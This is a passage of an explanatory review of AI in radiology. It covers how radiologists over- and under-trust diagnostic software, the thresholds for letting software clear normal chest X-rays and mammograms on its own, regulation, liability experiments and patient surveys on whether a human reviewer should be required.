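| 60 to 80 | −6.6 |
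| Over 80 | −16.8 |

Only 371 assessments fell in the bottom row, compared with 176,130 in the top one, so the worst predictions barely affect the average. But for those patients, a loss of 17 points could determine whether the radiologist reports a finding.

When the software's predictions were moderately too low, they tended to improve radiologists' accuracy, while predictions that were too high by the same amount tended to reduce it. Low predictions may have offset a tendency among radiologists to suspect abnormalities too readily, but Yu and colleagues warn against inferring how radiologists think from these patterns, because many other factors vary with the software's error.

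Radiologists may also follow the software to protect themselves, because someone who overrules an AI result stored in the patient's file may have to defend that decision in court. In a small 2023 pilot on chest X-rays, Bernstein and colleagues showed radiologists some incorrect AI results and varied whether the results would stay in the file. The incorrect results led to more mistakes, though the effect was somewhat weaker when radiologists believed the results would be deleted.

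### Five years of lung clot detection

Experiments can't show how radiologists behave after years with the same program. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) uses records of 117,063 scans to follow 389 radiologists at an American hospital system that installed software to find pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung arteries. The software moves suspicious CT scans up the worklist and displays an orange alert with a heat map over the suspected clot.

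Radiologists agreed with the software 84% of the time when it flagged a clot and 97% of the time when it found none. The 97% is weak evidence of trust, because most patients scanned for a suspected clot don't have one, and two readers working independently would still agree on most of them.

Radiologists rejected 30% of the software's flags in the first year and 12% in the second, after which the rate levelled off. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues suggest that radiologists may have learned that the software was usually right, or may have stopped checking it properly.

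Deciding between these explanations requires knowing how many flags were wrong. Rejecting 12% is about right if 12% of flags are false. In earlier research that the paper cites, such software had an average sensitivity of 88% and specificity of 86%. If 10% of patients have a clot, a program with that accuracy would flag 88 real clots and 126 false ones per 1,000 scans. Most of its flags would be wrong, and radiologists who accepted 88% of them would be far too trusting. The hospital's program may be much better, but its specificity would have to be almost 99% for 88% of its flags to be right, assuming the same sensitivity and share of patients with clots.

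Follow-up scans are weak evidence of whether the radiologists or the software was right. After radiologists had diagnosed a clot that the software did not flag, neither found a clot in 54% of repeat scans within 30 days. The radiologists might have been wrong the first time, or treatment might have dissolved the clot. Only 3.8% of patients had a repeat scan, and they are unlikely to be typical. Death rates stayed roughly the same after the software was introduced, but Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues have not yet estimated what would have happened without it.

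After five years, some radiologists still rejected half of the software's flags and others almost none, with no clear relationship to experience. The software also recorded how often they moved the cursor over an alert to inspect it. Those who inspected about a quarter of alerts agreed with 91% of flags, while those who inspected 8% and those who inspected 45% both agreed with 81%. The agreement rate alone therefore doesn't distinguish the low-inspection group, who seem to have been bypassing the alerts, from the high-inspection group, who seem to have been examining them.

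### Later display, confidence scores and explanations

Breast radiologists have a good reason to want AI marks at the end. If they have already searched the whole image, the marks can't influence where they look during that search. If they also record their opinion before the marks appear, the department can tell how they use them. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) draws on seven clinical studies in which clinicians gave their own diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. Comparing the first and final diagnoses shows which mistakes the clinicians corrected and which correct diagnoses they abandoned.

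Late display is less likely to correct automation neglect, because a radiologist who has already settled on an answer may be reluctant to change it. In one part of the chest X-ray experiment, 35 radiologists assessed 50 patients without AI and then again with it. Agarwal and colleagues estimated the weights of 0.26 and 0.88 from these radiologists and 33 others, who saw each case with and without AI in sessions at least two weeks apart. So underweighting appeared in a group that included many readers who saw the AI's output late. The experiment didn't directly compare early and late display, and a second look at the X-ray could have changed the 35 radiologists' answers even without AI.

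Showing confidence scores is not enough on its own either. The radiologists in this experiment saw a probability for every finding and had studied the software's published accuracy and 50 examples of its output, but they still did worse when its probability was in the middle of the range. Agarwal and colleagues' results suggest that radiologists would usually do better on such cases if a department hid these uncertain predictions. In their calculations, the best arrangement gives most cases either to the software alone or to an unaided radiologist, a form of role separation covered in the next section.

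In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, an experiment outside medicine, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) asked people to check facts with AI predictions and found that a different policy worked best for uncertain cases. The best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and show people its predictions on the rest, although showing them brought a negligible benefit. In both experiments, assistance added little. Whether uncertain predictions are harmful or merely useless may depend on the task, and a department could test this on its own old cases before deciding what to display.

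Explanations might help radiologists recognise a wrong prediction, since a mark on a normal blood vessel is easier to reject than a bare "70% nodule". Bernstein and colleagues found that wrong AI results led to fewer mistakes when the software outlined the suspicious area. Yu and colleagues recommend studying explanations, but warn that extra information takes effort to absorb. A heat map can't show what the software overlooked, and radiologists still disagreed about the lung clot program's flags even though it provided one.

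### Bias and neglect in the same reader

One radiologist can show both automation bias and automation neglect, partly because always giving the software the same weight can produce both. A reader who always moves a quarter of the way towards the software's answer moves too little when it is right and is still misled when it is wrong. By Agarwal and colleagues' definition, she shows only neglect, because she gives the software less weight than her own opinion. But if a false "normal" led her to dismiss a cancer, that could also be called bias. This is also how the radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment could underweight the software on average and still lose 17 points of accuracy on its worst predictions.

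In the fact-checking experiment, participants put less effort into cases where the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight, mainly because they had too much confidence in their own judgement rather than too little in the AI. If radiologists behave the same way, telling them that the software is excellent could make them search less carefully without making them more likely to accept its corrections.

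The two tendencies can also apply to different kinds of cases. Suppose a radiologist and a program disagree about whether a finding is present on 100 chest X-rays. Fifty of the disagreements concern rib fractures, and the program is right in 45 of them. The other 50 concern shadows behind the heart, and the program is right in 15 of them.

| What the radiologist does | Right on fractures | Right behind the heart | Total right |
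|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps her own answer every time | 5 | 35 | 40 |
| Accepts the program's answer every time | 45 | 15 | 60 |
| Accepts it on fractures only | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| Accepts it behind the heart only | 5 | 15 | 20 |

The last two radiologists both accept the program's answer in half of the disagreements, but one is right four times as often as the other. The one who gets 20 right rejects too many of the program's correct answers about fractures (neglect) and accepts too many of its wrong answers about the area behind the heart (bias). Training her to trust AI more would reduce the neglect but worsen the bias.

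The radiologist who gets 80 right has calibrated trust, meaning she relies on the software heavily where it is usually right and little where it is usually wrong. To do this, she has to know how accurate the program is on each type of finding, how accurate she is herself, and whether its output adds anything to what she has already seen in the image. A single accuracy figure from the vendor gives her none of these. Radiologists seem to recognize this. Those surveyed in Singapore for *Radiologists’ Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening* had most confidence in systems that developers had tested on local patients.

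She is also unlikely to learn how much to trust the tool from experience alone, at least in screening. If she reads 5,000 mammograms a year with the tool described earlier, it will mark about 1,250 of them, and about four of those marks will show a cancer she has missed. If she wrongly dismisses one of the four, she may not find out until the patient returns with a lump a year or two later, if she finds out at all. Her department can collect cases in which any of its radiologists disagreed with the tool and show them to her with their outcomes, sorted by type of finding. Twenty examples of small cancers that the tool marked and her colleagues dismissed would teach her more than several years of seeing the tool's marks on her own cases.

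## Letting AI report normal examinations alone

If radiologists often misjudge when to believe AI, a department can let the software issue the final reports on examinations it confidently classes as normal, and have radiologists read the others. Automation bias and automation neglect can't affect the reports AI issues alone, because no radiologist is deciding whether to trust its output. But there is also no radiologist to notice a tumour the AI missed.

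### Dividing work by step or by case

In *Beyond Assistance*, a July 2025 editorial in *Radiology*, Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol argued for role separation, in which AI and the radiologist do different steps or different cases instead of both judging the same one. Rajpurkar is a Harvard researcher who helped build the abdominal CT drafting system described earlier, and Topol is a cardiologist at Scripps Research. RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025) describes three models of role separation.

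In the AI-first model, AI does the first step, such as summarising the patient's records, and the radiologist then interprets the scan. In the doctor-first model, the radiologist interprets the scan and AI writes the report or suggests follow-up, much like the software that turns dictated findings into an impression. The case allocation model gives some examinations entirely to AI, some entirely to a radiologist, and the rest to both. Rajpurkar told Radiology Today that he considers this model the most promising.

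The editorial predicts that departments will switch between ways of dividing the work. A trauma centre, for instance, might have AI review chest X-rays first overnight but let doctors go first when it is teaching trainees. But dividing work by step helps only if the steps are really different. If a radiologist reads the same X-rays after seeing the AI's findings, both are judging the same image, and the biases can return.

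Case allocation avoids this, but software must analyse every examination to find the normal ones. If it classes an abnormal examination as normal, the diagnosis is missed. Rajpurkar and Topol don't think complete automation is the best arrangement, and they want hospitals to test each model in pilot programmes and publish the results.

### Setting the threshold

Software that rules out disease gives each examination a score and clears those below a threshold. In one Danish study, the software estimated the likelihood of 85 findings on each chest X-ray. Its vendor put these estimates on a common scale and used the highest as the overall score, so one suspicious finding was enough to stop an X-ray from being cleared. To choose a threshold, researchers run the software on X-rays that specialists have already labelled, then decide what share of the abnormal ones they can tolerate falling below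 the threshold.

That study was *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting* (2024), by Louis Plesner and colleagues. They used X-rays of 1,961 patients from four Danish hospitals in January 2020. Two chest radiologists labelled 1,231 as remarkable, meaning they showed something abnormal, and 730 as unremarkable. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the published figures.

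| Sensitivity | Unremarkable X-rays cleared | Abnormal X-rays cleared by mistake | Share of all X-rays cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 179 (24.5%) | About 1 | 9% |
| 99.0% | 344 (47.1%) | About 12 | 18% |
| 98.0% | 385 (52.7%) | About 25 | 21% |

Relaxing the threshold from 99.9% to 99.0% clears 165 more unremarkable X-rays and misses 11 more abnormal ones, a ratio of 15 to 1. Relaxing it further to 98.0% clears only 41 more and misses about 13 more, a ratio of 3 to 1. Based on these figures, a hospital would need a good reason to go below 99%. The 99.9% result is less certain than it looks, because it rests on one miss and the researchers measured performance on the same X-rays they used to find the thresholds. Another 1,231 abnormal X-rays might produce four or five misses.

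The severity of the misses matters too. When Plesner and colleagues set the software to match the sensitivity of the hospitals' original reports (87.2%), the software and the radiologists each missed 158 abnormal X-rays, but 27 of the software's misses were critical, compared with 14 of the radiologists'. A finding was critical if it should make a radiologist phone the referring doctor, check that the treating team already knew, or insist on follow-up imaging. In RSNA's *AI Can Help Rule Out Abnormal Pathology on Chest X-rays* (2024), Plesner suggests that radiologists do better because they consider the patient's clinical situation. Software working alone therefore has to be more sensitive than the radiologists it replaces. In this study, it made no more critical misses than they did once its sensitivity reached 95.4%.

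One patient was a 67-year-old woman whose tumour looked like a harmless thickening of the lung's lining. Her radiologist sent her for a CT scan. The software would have cleared her X-ray at the 98.0% setting but not at 99.0%.

*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner, Müller and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study by the same group, used a stricter definition of normal, and the software cleared far fewer X-rays. Of the 1,529 patients' X-rays, 1,100 were abnormal. The software cleared 120 of the 429 normal X-rays, or 7.8% of the total, and missed 10 of the abnormal ones, including one of the 617 that were critical. It identified 99.1% of the abnormal X-rays, against 72.3% for the original radiology reports, but it did so by flagging 1,399 of the 1,529 X-rays as possibly abnormal. Radiologists may also have seen minor abnormalities and left them out of their reports. The X-rays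 in both studies came from Danish hospitals in the same month, so the two samples may overlap.

Doctors have no agreed definition of a normal chest X-ray. In *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) point out that what is normal for an elderly patient with chronic lung disease may not be normal for a healthy young one. They want manufacturers to disclose the definition their software uses. A report of "normal" can also mislead even when it is correct. If the 64-year-old smoker with the cough had first had an X-ray that didn't show his nodule, software might have correctly reported it as normal. A radiologist who read the request could have added that he needed a CT anyway.

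### The effect of prevalence

The same software can be much safer in one place than in another. Suppose it has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 28%, about the same as in the 2023 study. The table compares two sets of 10,000 scans, one from a hospital where most patients are ill and one from a clinic where few are.

| | Hospital | Clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal scans | 6,000 | 1,000 |
| Normal scans cleared | 1,120 | 2,520 |
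| Abnormal scans cleared by mistake | 60 | 10 |
| Total cleared | 1,180 | 2,530 |
| Share of cleared scans that are abnormal | 5% | 0.4% |

At the hospital, about one in 20 patients the AI reports as normal has something abnormal, compared with one in 253 at the clinic. The AI also saves more than twice as many readings at the clinic. In the 2023 study, where 72% of X-rays were abnormal, the software had a sensitivity above 99%, but 10 of the 130 X-rays it cleared (one in 13) were abnormal. Only one of those ten errors was critical.

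*Large-Scale Study on AI's Impact on Identifying Chest Radiographs* tested similar software on 14,057 outpatients, 29.3% of whom had a finding that needed action. The software cleared about 2,940 X-rays, about 45 of them (1.5%) wrongly. Around eight of the 45 had significant findings and none had critical ones. The study reports a sensitivity of 29.1% and a specificity of 98.9%, which a buyer could easily misread because the researchers counted the absence of disease as the positive result. Sensitivity here is the share of normal X-rays that the software cleared, and specificity is the share of abnormal X-rays that it did not clear.

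The calculation in the table assumes that sensitivity is the same everywhere, but it might not be, since outpatients may have earlier and fainter disease than people in hospital. *Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload* reports broadly similar performance across studies of different populations, which is fairly reassuring. The paper's own software identified half of the normal X-rays, which would cut the number radiologists read by 15%. It puts earlier estimates of this reduction at 8% to 17%.

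These figures are well below the 40% of X-rays that Langlotz assumes AI will take over. He cites research in which AI could clear up to 40% of outpatient X-rays, but the outpatient study above found only about half that. If normal X-rays are quicker to read, the share of reading time saved is smaller than the share of X-rays cleared. For example, if they take half as long as abnormal ones, clearing 18% of X-rays at the Danish study's 99.0% setting saves about 12% of reading time.

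### Mammograms with two readers, one or none

Breast screening should suit autonomous reporting better because so few of the women screened have cancer. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) describes a study of 30,724 three-dimensional mammograms from Norway's screening programme. Under the study's proposal, AI would read every examination first and send only the high-risk ones to a radiologist. In the retrospective data, this would have reduced human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers found at screening. Among 10,000 women, 60 of them with such a cancer, AI would clear about 7,000 and miss one or two cancers, or about one for every 4,300 women cleared.

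Most AI in breast screening works alongside radiologists without replacing any of them, but some arrangements use AI to reduce the number of radiologists who read a mammogram. The Berlin company Vara had already won European approval for an independent second reader, which can replace one of the two radiologists (Vara, 2026). Vara's newer product and the Norwegian proposal remove both radiologists from some examinations.

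| Arrangement | Radiologists reading a low-risk mammogram | Radiologists reading a high-risk mammogram |
|---|---|---|
| Standard double reading | 2 | 2 |
| AI as independent second reader | 1 | 1 |
| The Swedish MASAI trial | 1 | 2 |
| Norwegian proposal | 0 | 1 |
| Vara's autonomous triage | 0 | At least 1 |

The MASAI trial is the best evidence on AI in breast screening, but supporters of autonomous reporting could easily claim too much from it, because at least one radiologist read every examination. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI-supported group, the software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9, and two read those scoring 10. The software also marked suspicious areas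 for the radiologists.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that were diagnosed before the next round or within two years of a woman's last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88. The researchers had decided in advance to call AI "non-inferior" if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, a ratio of 1.20. The margin of error ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly passed. Allegretto writes in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* that AI reduces interval cancers by 12%, but chance could easily explain that difference.

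The gain in sensitivity is more convincing. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Radiologists' workload fell by 44%, according to Medical Brief's *Will AI replace radiologists, or make them even better?* A department can reasonably conclude that, with this kind of software, one reader can replace two for most mammograms. The trial can't show what would happen with no reader, because the single radiologist may have found cancers that the software had given a low score.

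Other research suggests that a threshold safe for deciding whether an examination needs one reader or two is far too loose for deciding whether it needs a reader at all. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that the older version of the software, which MASAI used, gave 87.1% of the cancers found at screening a score of 10. If it had cleared every examination scoring 1 to 9 without a reader, it would have missed about one in eight of these cancers. The newer version would have missed about one in 15.

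### What the rules allow

In 2022, the software company Oxipit obtained a CE mark for ChestLink, allowing it to sell the software in the European Union. ChestLink writes and issues reports on chest X-rays in which it finds no abnormality. Nash and colleagues describe the mark as the first for autonomous reporting of chest X-rays. ChestLink is in Class IIb, the second-highest of the four risk classes for medical devices.

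On 2 September 2026, Vara announced a Class IIb certificate for what it calls autonomous triage. The software can report mammograms it classes as clearly normal without a radiologist reading them, but only in organised screening, so it can't be used for a woman who has found a lump. The company's release does not name the certifying body or give the share of mammograms the software clears or the number of cancers it misses. Any screening programme considering the software would need both figures.

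Vara cites PRAIM, its German study of 461,818 women, as evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, points out that PRAIM tested a different mode. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* explains that the German programme requires two radiologists to interpret each mammogram. PRAIM, like MASAI, therefore can't directly show what happens when nobody reads a mammogram.

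Vara gives much of the credit for the certificate to ATMON, a monitoring system that tracks each site's equipment, recall rate and cancer detection rate. If these move outside set limits, ATMON returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara's chief executive, Jonas Muff, compares the arrangement to an autopilot that tells the pilots when to take over. The comparison works for a fault that affects a whole site, such as a new mammography machine whose images the software misreads, but not for a single missed cancer, which wouldn't move any of these figures outside its limits.

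Vara says that ATMON provides the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require of high-risk systems. Article 14 of the Act requires that people can effectively oversee such a system in use and override its output. The Act requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where two people must check each match. So monitoring can probably satisfy the Act in radiology, provided that a radiologist can call back an examination the software has cleared. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

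British law is stricter. The Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations require every examination to have an identified referrer, practitioner and operator, and Nash and colleagues conclude that a human operator must sign the report. That person need not be a radiologist, since trained radiographers also report X-rays in Britain. On their reading, a hospital could buy ChestLink but couldn't legally use it as intended. The regulations apply only to ionising radiation, so they don't cover MRI or ultrasound. Data protection law also gives patients the right to refuse significant decisions made entirely by automated means. Nash and colleagues want the regulations amended once there are agreed safety standards.

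Medical Brief reported, in an article that seems to date from about 2024, that every program the FDA had cleared required human involvement. That claim holds only for radiology. The FDA authorised an automated retinal test for diabetic damage in 2018, so it does not object in principle to autonomous diagnosis. Oxipit was preparing a US application for ChestLink when the article appeared.

Even with FDA clearance, American clinics could not use a product like Vara's on its own to read mammograms unless Congress or the FDA changed the rules. The Mammography Quality Standards Act and its regulations require a doctor with specific training and experience to interpret each mammogram, and the report must name that doctor. For other scans, the bigger obstacle may be Medicare and Medicaid's payment rule on the final read.

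### From permission to use

A CE mark doesn't show that any hospital uses the product without a radiologist. Muff writes that screening programmes will not adopt autonomous triage "tomorrow, and they are not meant to", and that some national guidelines do not yet permit it. Vara claims that more than half of Germany's organised breast screening runs on its software, but that figure covers the software in general and isn't evidence that anyone uses the autonomous mode.

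A department may also have software that can report alone but not allow it to. *A holistic approach to implementing artificial intelligence in radiology* describes a hospital where a program that separates normal from abnormal chest X-rays is a full part of the workflow. The program could automate the reports on about 20% of normal X-rays, or roughly 9% of all the hospital's chest X-rays, since about 45% are normal. But its results appear in the radiologists' worklist, which suggests that radiologists still look at these X-rays. A department that hears of a hospital "automating" its normal reports should check whether radiologists still sign them.

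### What radiologists say about it

Probably few radiologists have worked with software that reports alone, so most opinions come from those who have used assistive AI or have only been asked to imagine AI working alone. Very few of the Swedish breast radiologists surveyed by Högberg and colleagues preferred AI alone. Kristina Lång, who led the MASAI trial, is quoted in Medical Brief as saying that a radiologist must make the final diagnosis in every case. If an algorithm misses a cancer, she said, "that's going to be very negative for trust in the caregiver". She said this before the trial's interval cancer results were published, but her comment on those results was still about AI supporting radiologists.

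Her objection is more about trust than accuracy, and better software might not resolve it. Patients may forgive a doctor who misses a cancer more readily than a programme that misses one without having a doctor look at the images. But double reading in MASAI also missed about a quarter of cancers, and a programme with too few radiologists may lose trust by making women wait.

Saurabh Jha, who defended autonomous chest X-ray reading in the RSNA debate, finds assistive AI more irritating than autonomous AI. He compares it to a passenger who comments on everything in the road: "If you want to help me drive then you take over the driving". But he thinks radiologists could step away only if the software were extremely accurate. Chad McClennan, who has a commercial interest because his company sells AI for ultrasound, blames the slow progress in America on radiologists' discomfort rather than the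 technology.

Nash and colleagues, most of whom work in British hospitals, worry that if AI removes the normal X-rays, radiologists will spend their days on difficult cases and may tire sooner. Radiologists might also lose their sense of what normal looks like, and trainees might never acquire it. Nash and colleagues suggest mixing some normal X-rays back into the worklist and giving trainees a selection to study.

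With current software, radiologists would still see plenty of normal scans. In the hospital example above, the share of abnormal scans in the radiologists' queue rises only from 60% to 67%, and in the clinic from 10% to 13%. Even if AI cleared 70% of mammograms, as in the Norwegian proposal, about 98% of those left would show no cancer. Losing the easy cases is a more immediate problem. The software clears the most obviously normal scans, so the normal ones left for radiologists are those with an old scar, an awkward shadow or a badly positioned patient. A radiologist who used to read 100 X-rays a day, 20 of them in a few seconds each, can't be expected to read 100 a day once AI takes the quick ones.

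## The arguments for and against requiring a human reviewer

Most proposals to drop human review of some examinations would still have radiologists read those that AI marks as suspicious. The dispute is about the examinations AI classifies as normal, which are the great majority in screening. Supporters of compulsory review argue that a radiologist makes different mistakes from the software, knows things about the patient that the image doesn't show, and can be held responsible for an error. Opponents argue that review often adds little and takes up time that other patients need.

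### Whether two readers miss the same things

Langlotz argues that a hospital shouldn't let a program work alone just because it finds more than radiologists do. In a hypothetical case reported in Assodigitale's *L'IA non sostituisce i radiologi, ma ne trasforma profondamente il lavoro* (2026), a program finds 95% of the lung nodules on chest CT scans and radiologists find 90%, but a radiologist would still catch some of the 5% that the program misses.

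Of 1,000 nodules, the program would miss 50. If the radiologist's misses are independent of the program's, she would also miss 10% of those 50, so together they would miss only 5 (0.5%). If she always defers to the program, her review would catch none of the 50, and the miss rate would stay at 5%.

The 0.5% figure also depends on her accepting every correct mark. On her own she would miss 100 of the 1,000 nodules, and the program would find 95 of those if its misses are independent of hers. Any of those 95 will still go unreported if she dismisses its mark as a false alarm. The table shows how many nodules go unreported if she searches the scan properly and then looks at the program's marks.

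| Of the program's 50 misses, she also misses | Accepts every correct mark | Dismisses a third of correct marks on nodules she missed | Dismisses all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 (independent) | 5 | 37 | 100 |
| 25 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
| 50 (complete overlap) | 50 | 67 | 100 |

The program alone misses 50, so in four of the nine cases adding a radiologist makes the result worse.

The evidence favours something between independence and complete deference. Radiologists at Northwestern caught nine urgent pneumothoraces that the AI drafts had reported as absent, but most of these were small or doubtful. The software therefore seems to miss the cases that radiologists also find difficult, so assuming independence is too optimistic. Radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment underweighted the software's evidence, but its worst predictions still misled them, so neither complete deference nor perfect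 acceptance describes them well.

A hospital should treat 0.5% as the best case. Sensitivity rose with AI in the MASAI trial, which gives some reason to expect a benefit from combining AI with radiologists. But the trial had no group in which AI worked alone, so it can't show how much the radiologists added.

A second program from another company could also catch some of the abnormalities the first one misses, and would cost much less than a radiologist. But programs trained on similar images may miss the same abnormalities, and a hospital would need to test the pair on its own cases before relying on them.

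### What the radiologist knows about the patient

Air under the diaphragm on a chest X-ray can mean a perforated bowel, an emergency, but it is also normal the day after abdominal surgery. A radiologist who knows about the operation writes a different report from one who doesn't, although the images may look identical. Software given only the image can't make this distinction.

Knowing a patient's history may help radiologists less than they think. In the chest X-ray experiment, it reduced their error by only 4.0%, though it probably matters more in cases like the one after surgery.

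Software can also use some of this information. Northwestern's drafting model receives the reason for the examination, and according to the ACR's 2026 guidance on AI, software can analyse earlier reports and doctors' notes as well as images. A program that reads the whole record could find the operation even if the referring doctor forgot to mention it. It could also repeat an old mistake in the notes, and it can't phone the ward to check. Access to the record should narrow the gap with radiologists, but a department needs to see this tested on patients like its own, with records as incomplete as usual.

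Rare diseases are harder for both AI and radiologists to detect. *Radiologist burnout* notes that current algorithms struggle with poor-quality images, unusual patterns and rare lesions. Suppose a disease appears on one scan in 100,000. A test on 10,000 scans has about a 10% chance of including at least one case, so a vendor's sensitivity of 99% doesn't measure how well the algorithm detects this disease. A radiologist who reads 15,000 scans a year would see it about once every seven years, and she may not recognise it either.

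A radiologist may notice that something looks wrong without being able to name it, and ask a colleague. Software can do something similar if it has learned what normal scans look like and refers anything that differs for review. A program that checks a fixed list of findings, as the Danish researchers' program did, could miss a disease that isn't on the list and clear the scan.

### Who answers for an error

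Requiring a radiologist to sign every report has the advantage that a patient harmed by a missed tumour knows who was responsible for reading the scan. But the prospect of blame also affects how the radiologist reviews the software's output.

Bernstein and colleagues tested this in an experiment published in *NEJM AI* in 2025 and described in Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025). More than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed a stroke patient's brain bleed. In the other, a radiologist had missed a chest abnormality, and the patient died after a delay in treatment. The researchers randomly varied whether AI was involved, whether it had found the abnormality, and whether the jurors learned its error rate. These are the results for the brain bleed case.

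| What the mock jurors read | Share siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist worked without AI | 56% |
| AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| AI also missed the bleed, and jurors learned its false omission rate | About 33% |
| AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

The false omission rate is the share of the software's "normal" results that are wrong. Bernstein thinks people expect AI to be perfect and judge radiologists more kindly once they learn that it isn't. The 6-point difference between the first two rows could be due to chance, but the rise to nearly 75% is too large for that. Brown University doesn't say how much disclosing error rates helped radiologists who had contradicted a correct AI result, the group that most needs the protection.

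The same group then tested whether a different order of work would reduce blame. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* reports that 282 mock jurors read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% thought he had failed in his duty of care when he had read the scan only once, after seeing the flag, compared with 53% when he had read it both before and after. Allowing for chance, the true difference is probably between about 11 and 33 percentage points. Many breast radiologists also prefer to read scans before seeing the AI's output, but reading twice takes longer. AJMC (2026) points out that nobody yet knows whether reading twice reduces blame when AI misses the abnormality too.

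These jurors read short summaries, whereas real ones hear expert witnesses and argue with each other. Experts may not be much more forgiving, however. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (2026), Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues asked 248 German physicians and about 2,500 American and German adults to judge a doctor whose patient had come to harm after chemotherapy. The physicians stood in for the medical experts on whom German courts rely heavily. When AI had recommended the standard dose, the physicians rated the doctor's decision at 6.03 out of 7 for reasonableness if he had followed the advice and 5.31 if he had rejected it. When AI had recommended a non-standard dose, following or rejecting it made no clear difference. The experiment offers only indirect evidence about reading scans, because it concerned drug doses and because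 rejecting the standard-dose advice also meant departing from standard care.

Grayson Baird, who worked on both juror experiments, told Penn State that radiologists have an incentive not to disagree with AI, because a mistaken disagreement "will be used against you". Patients then suffer anxiety and unnecessary tests. The incentive also weakens the argument that human review helps because radiologists and AI make different errors, since a reviewer who is afraid to disagree with the software is less likely to correct it.

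Requiring sign-off is hardest to defend when the radiologist has no time to check the reports. Suppose a hospital gives her an hour to approve 240 AI reports on chest X-rays. She has 15 seconds for each, about a tenth of what the earlier time budget allows for a careful check. If she misses a tumour, the record will show that she approved the report, and she will take the blame even though her schedule made a careful check impossible. Her sign-off then protects the hospital and the vendor far more than it protects the patient.

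The need for someone to answer for errors therefore doesn't settle whether a radiologist must read every scan. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) lists other possibilities, including shared liability between the manufacturer and the hospital, or between the manufacturer and the government. For autonomous AI, the manufacturer could bear all the liability. Making manufacturers pay would give them a reason to set cautious thresholds, but compensation comes only after the patient has been harmed, and a small company might go bankrupt before paying. Some of the College's members believe that a clinician will always carry part of the responsibility, however much of the work AI does. The College wants a national deliberation to decide how to assign liability, and to also consider doctors who cause harm by failing to use AI.

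Patients seem to favour AI and radiologists sharing the blame for errors. In a survey of 1,041 patients at a Dublin hospital, 63% would hold both responsible for an error if both had read the images, and 20% would hold only the radiologist responsible, according to Silverberg in RSNA's daily bulletin.

### What patients want, and what follows if AI is better

Few patients want AI to read their scans alone. The Dublin researchers asked about this, as did pollsters in two American surveys in 2026. Pew Research Center's *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults. *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds* (Thompson, 2026) covers a West Health-Gallup survey of 5,330 adults, published in November.

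| Survey | AI alone | AI with a doctor involved |
|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, analysing medical scans | 6% | 60%, if a human does a final review |
| West Health-Gallup, reviewing images | 13% | 53%, if a doctor can override it |
| Dublin patients, interpreting their own images | 20.4% | 67.3%, alongside a radiologist |

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the spread in the first column. Pew's respondents had to choose between AI alone, AI with a final human review and no AI, so someone who would tolerate AI alone but preferred a check would have chosen the check. The Dublin patients could agree to both AI alone and a combined reading. They had also volunteered to fill in a questionnaire in one hospital's waiting areas, and 85% were white Irish.

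Support for involving a doctor can also mean different things. In the Gallup survey, 53% were comfortable with AI reviewing images if a doctor could override it, and 52% with a doctor reviewing them with some help from AI. Respondents may have cared little about the difference, or assumed that a doctor who can override AI looks at every image. Under the AMA's Level II, a doctor can have the power to stop a report yet never open the scan. A hospital that uses these surveys to justify such a system should first ask its patients whether this is what they mean by a doctor's oversight.

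Doctors underestimate patients' willingness to involve AI, according to the same survey. A majority of patients (56%) were comfortable with AI making diagnosis or treatment decisions that their doctor could override, but only 36% of doctors thought most of their patients would be. Because the first figure is a share of patients and the second is a share of doctors, the 20-percentage-point gap that the survey's organisers report doesn't measure how far doctors underestimate patients.

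AuntMinnie reports that 67.2% of the Dublin patients would prefer a radiologist even if AI were more accurate. They may want a person to take responsibility, or they may find it hard to believe in the more accurate AI they were asked to imagine. The survey didn't specify how much more accurate the AI would be. A patient who prefers a radiologist when the difference is one missed cancer in 10,000 might change her mind if it were one in 100.

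If AI proves more accurate, patients who want a radiologist should still be able to have one, just as they can refuse a treatment that would help them. Their preference is a weaker reason to deny AI-only reading to patients who would accept it, or to make others wait longer for results. A screening programme could let each woman choose, provided it told her how many cancers each method misses and how long each takes. If most women chose a radiologist, the programme would save less time than planned.

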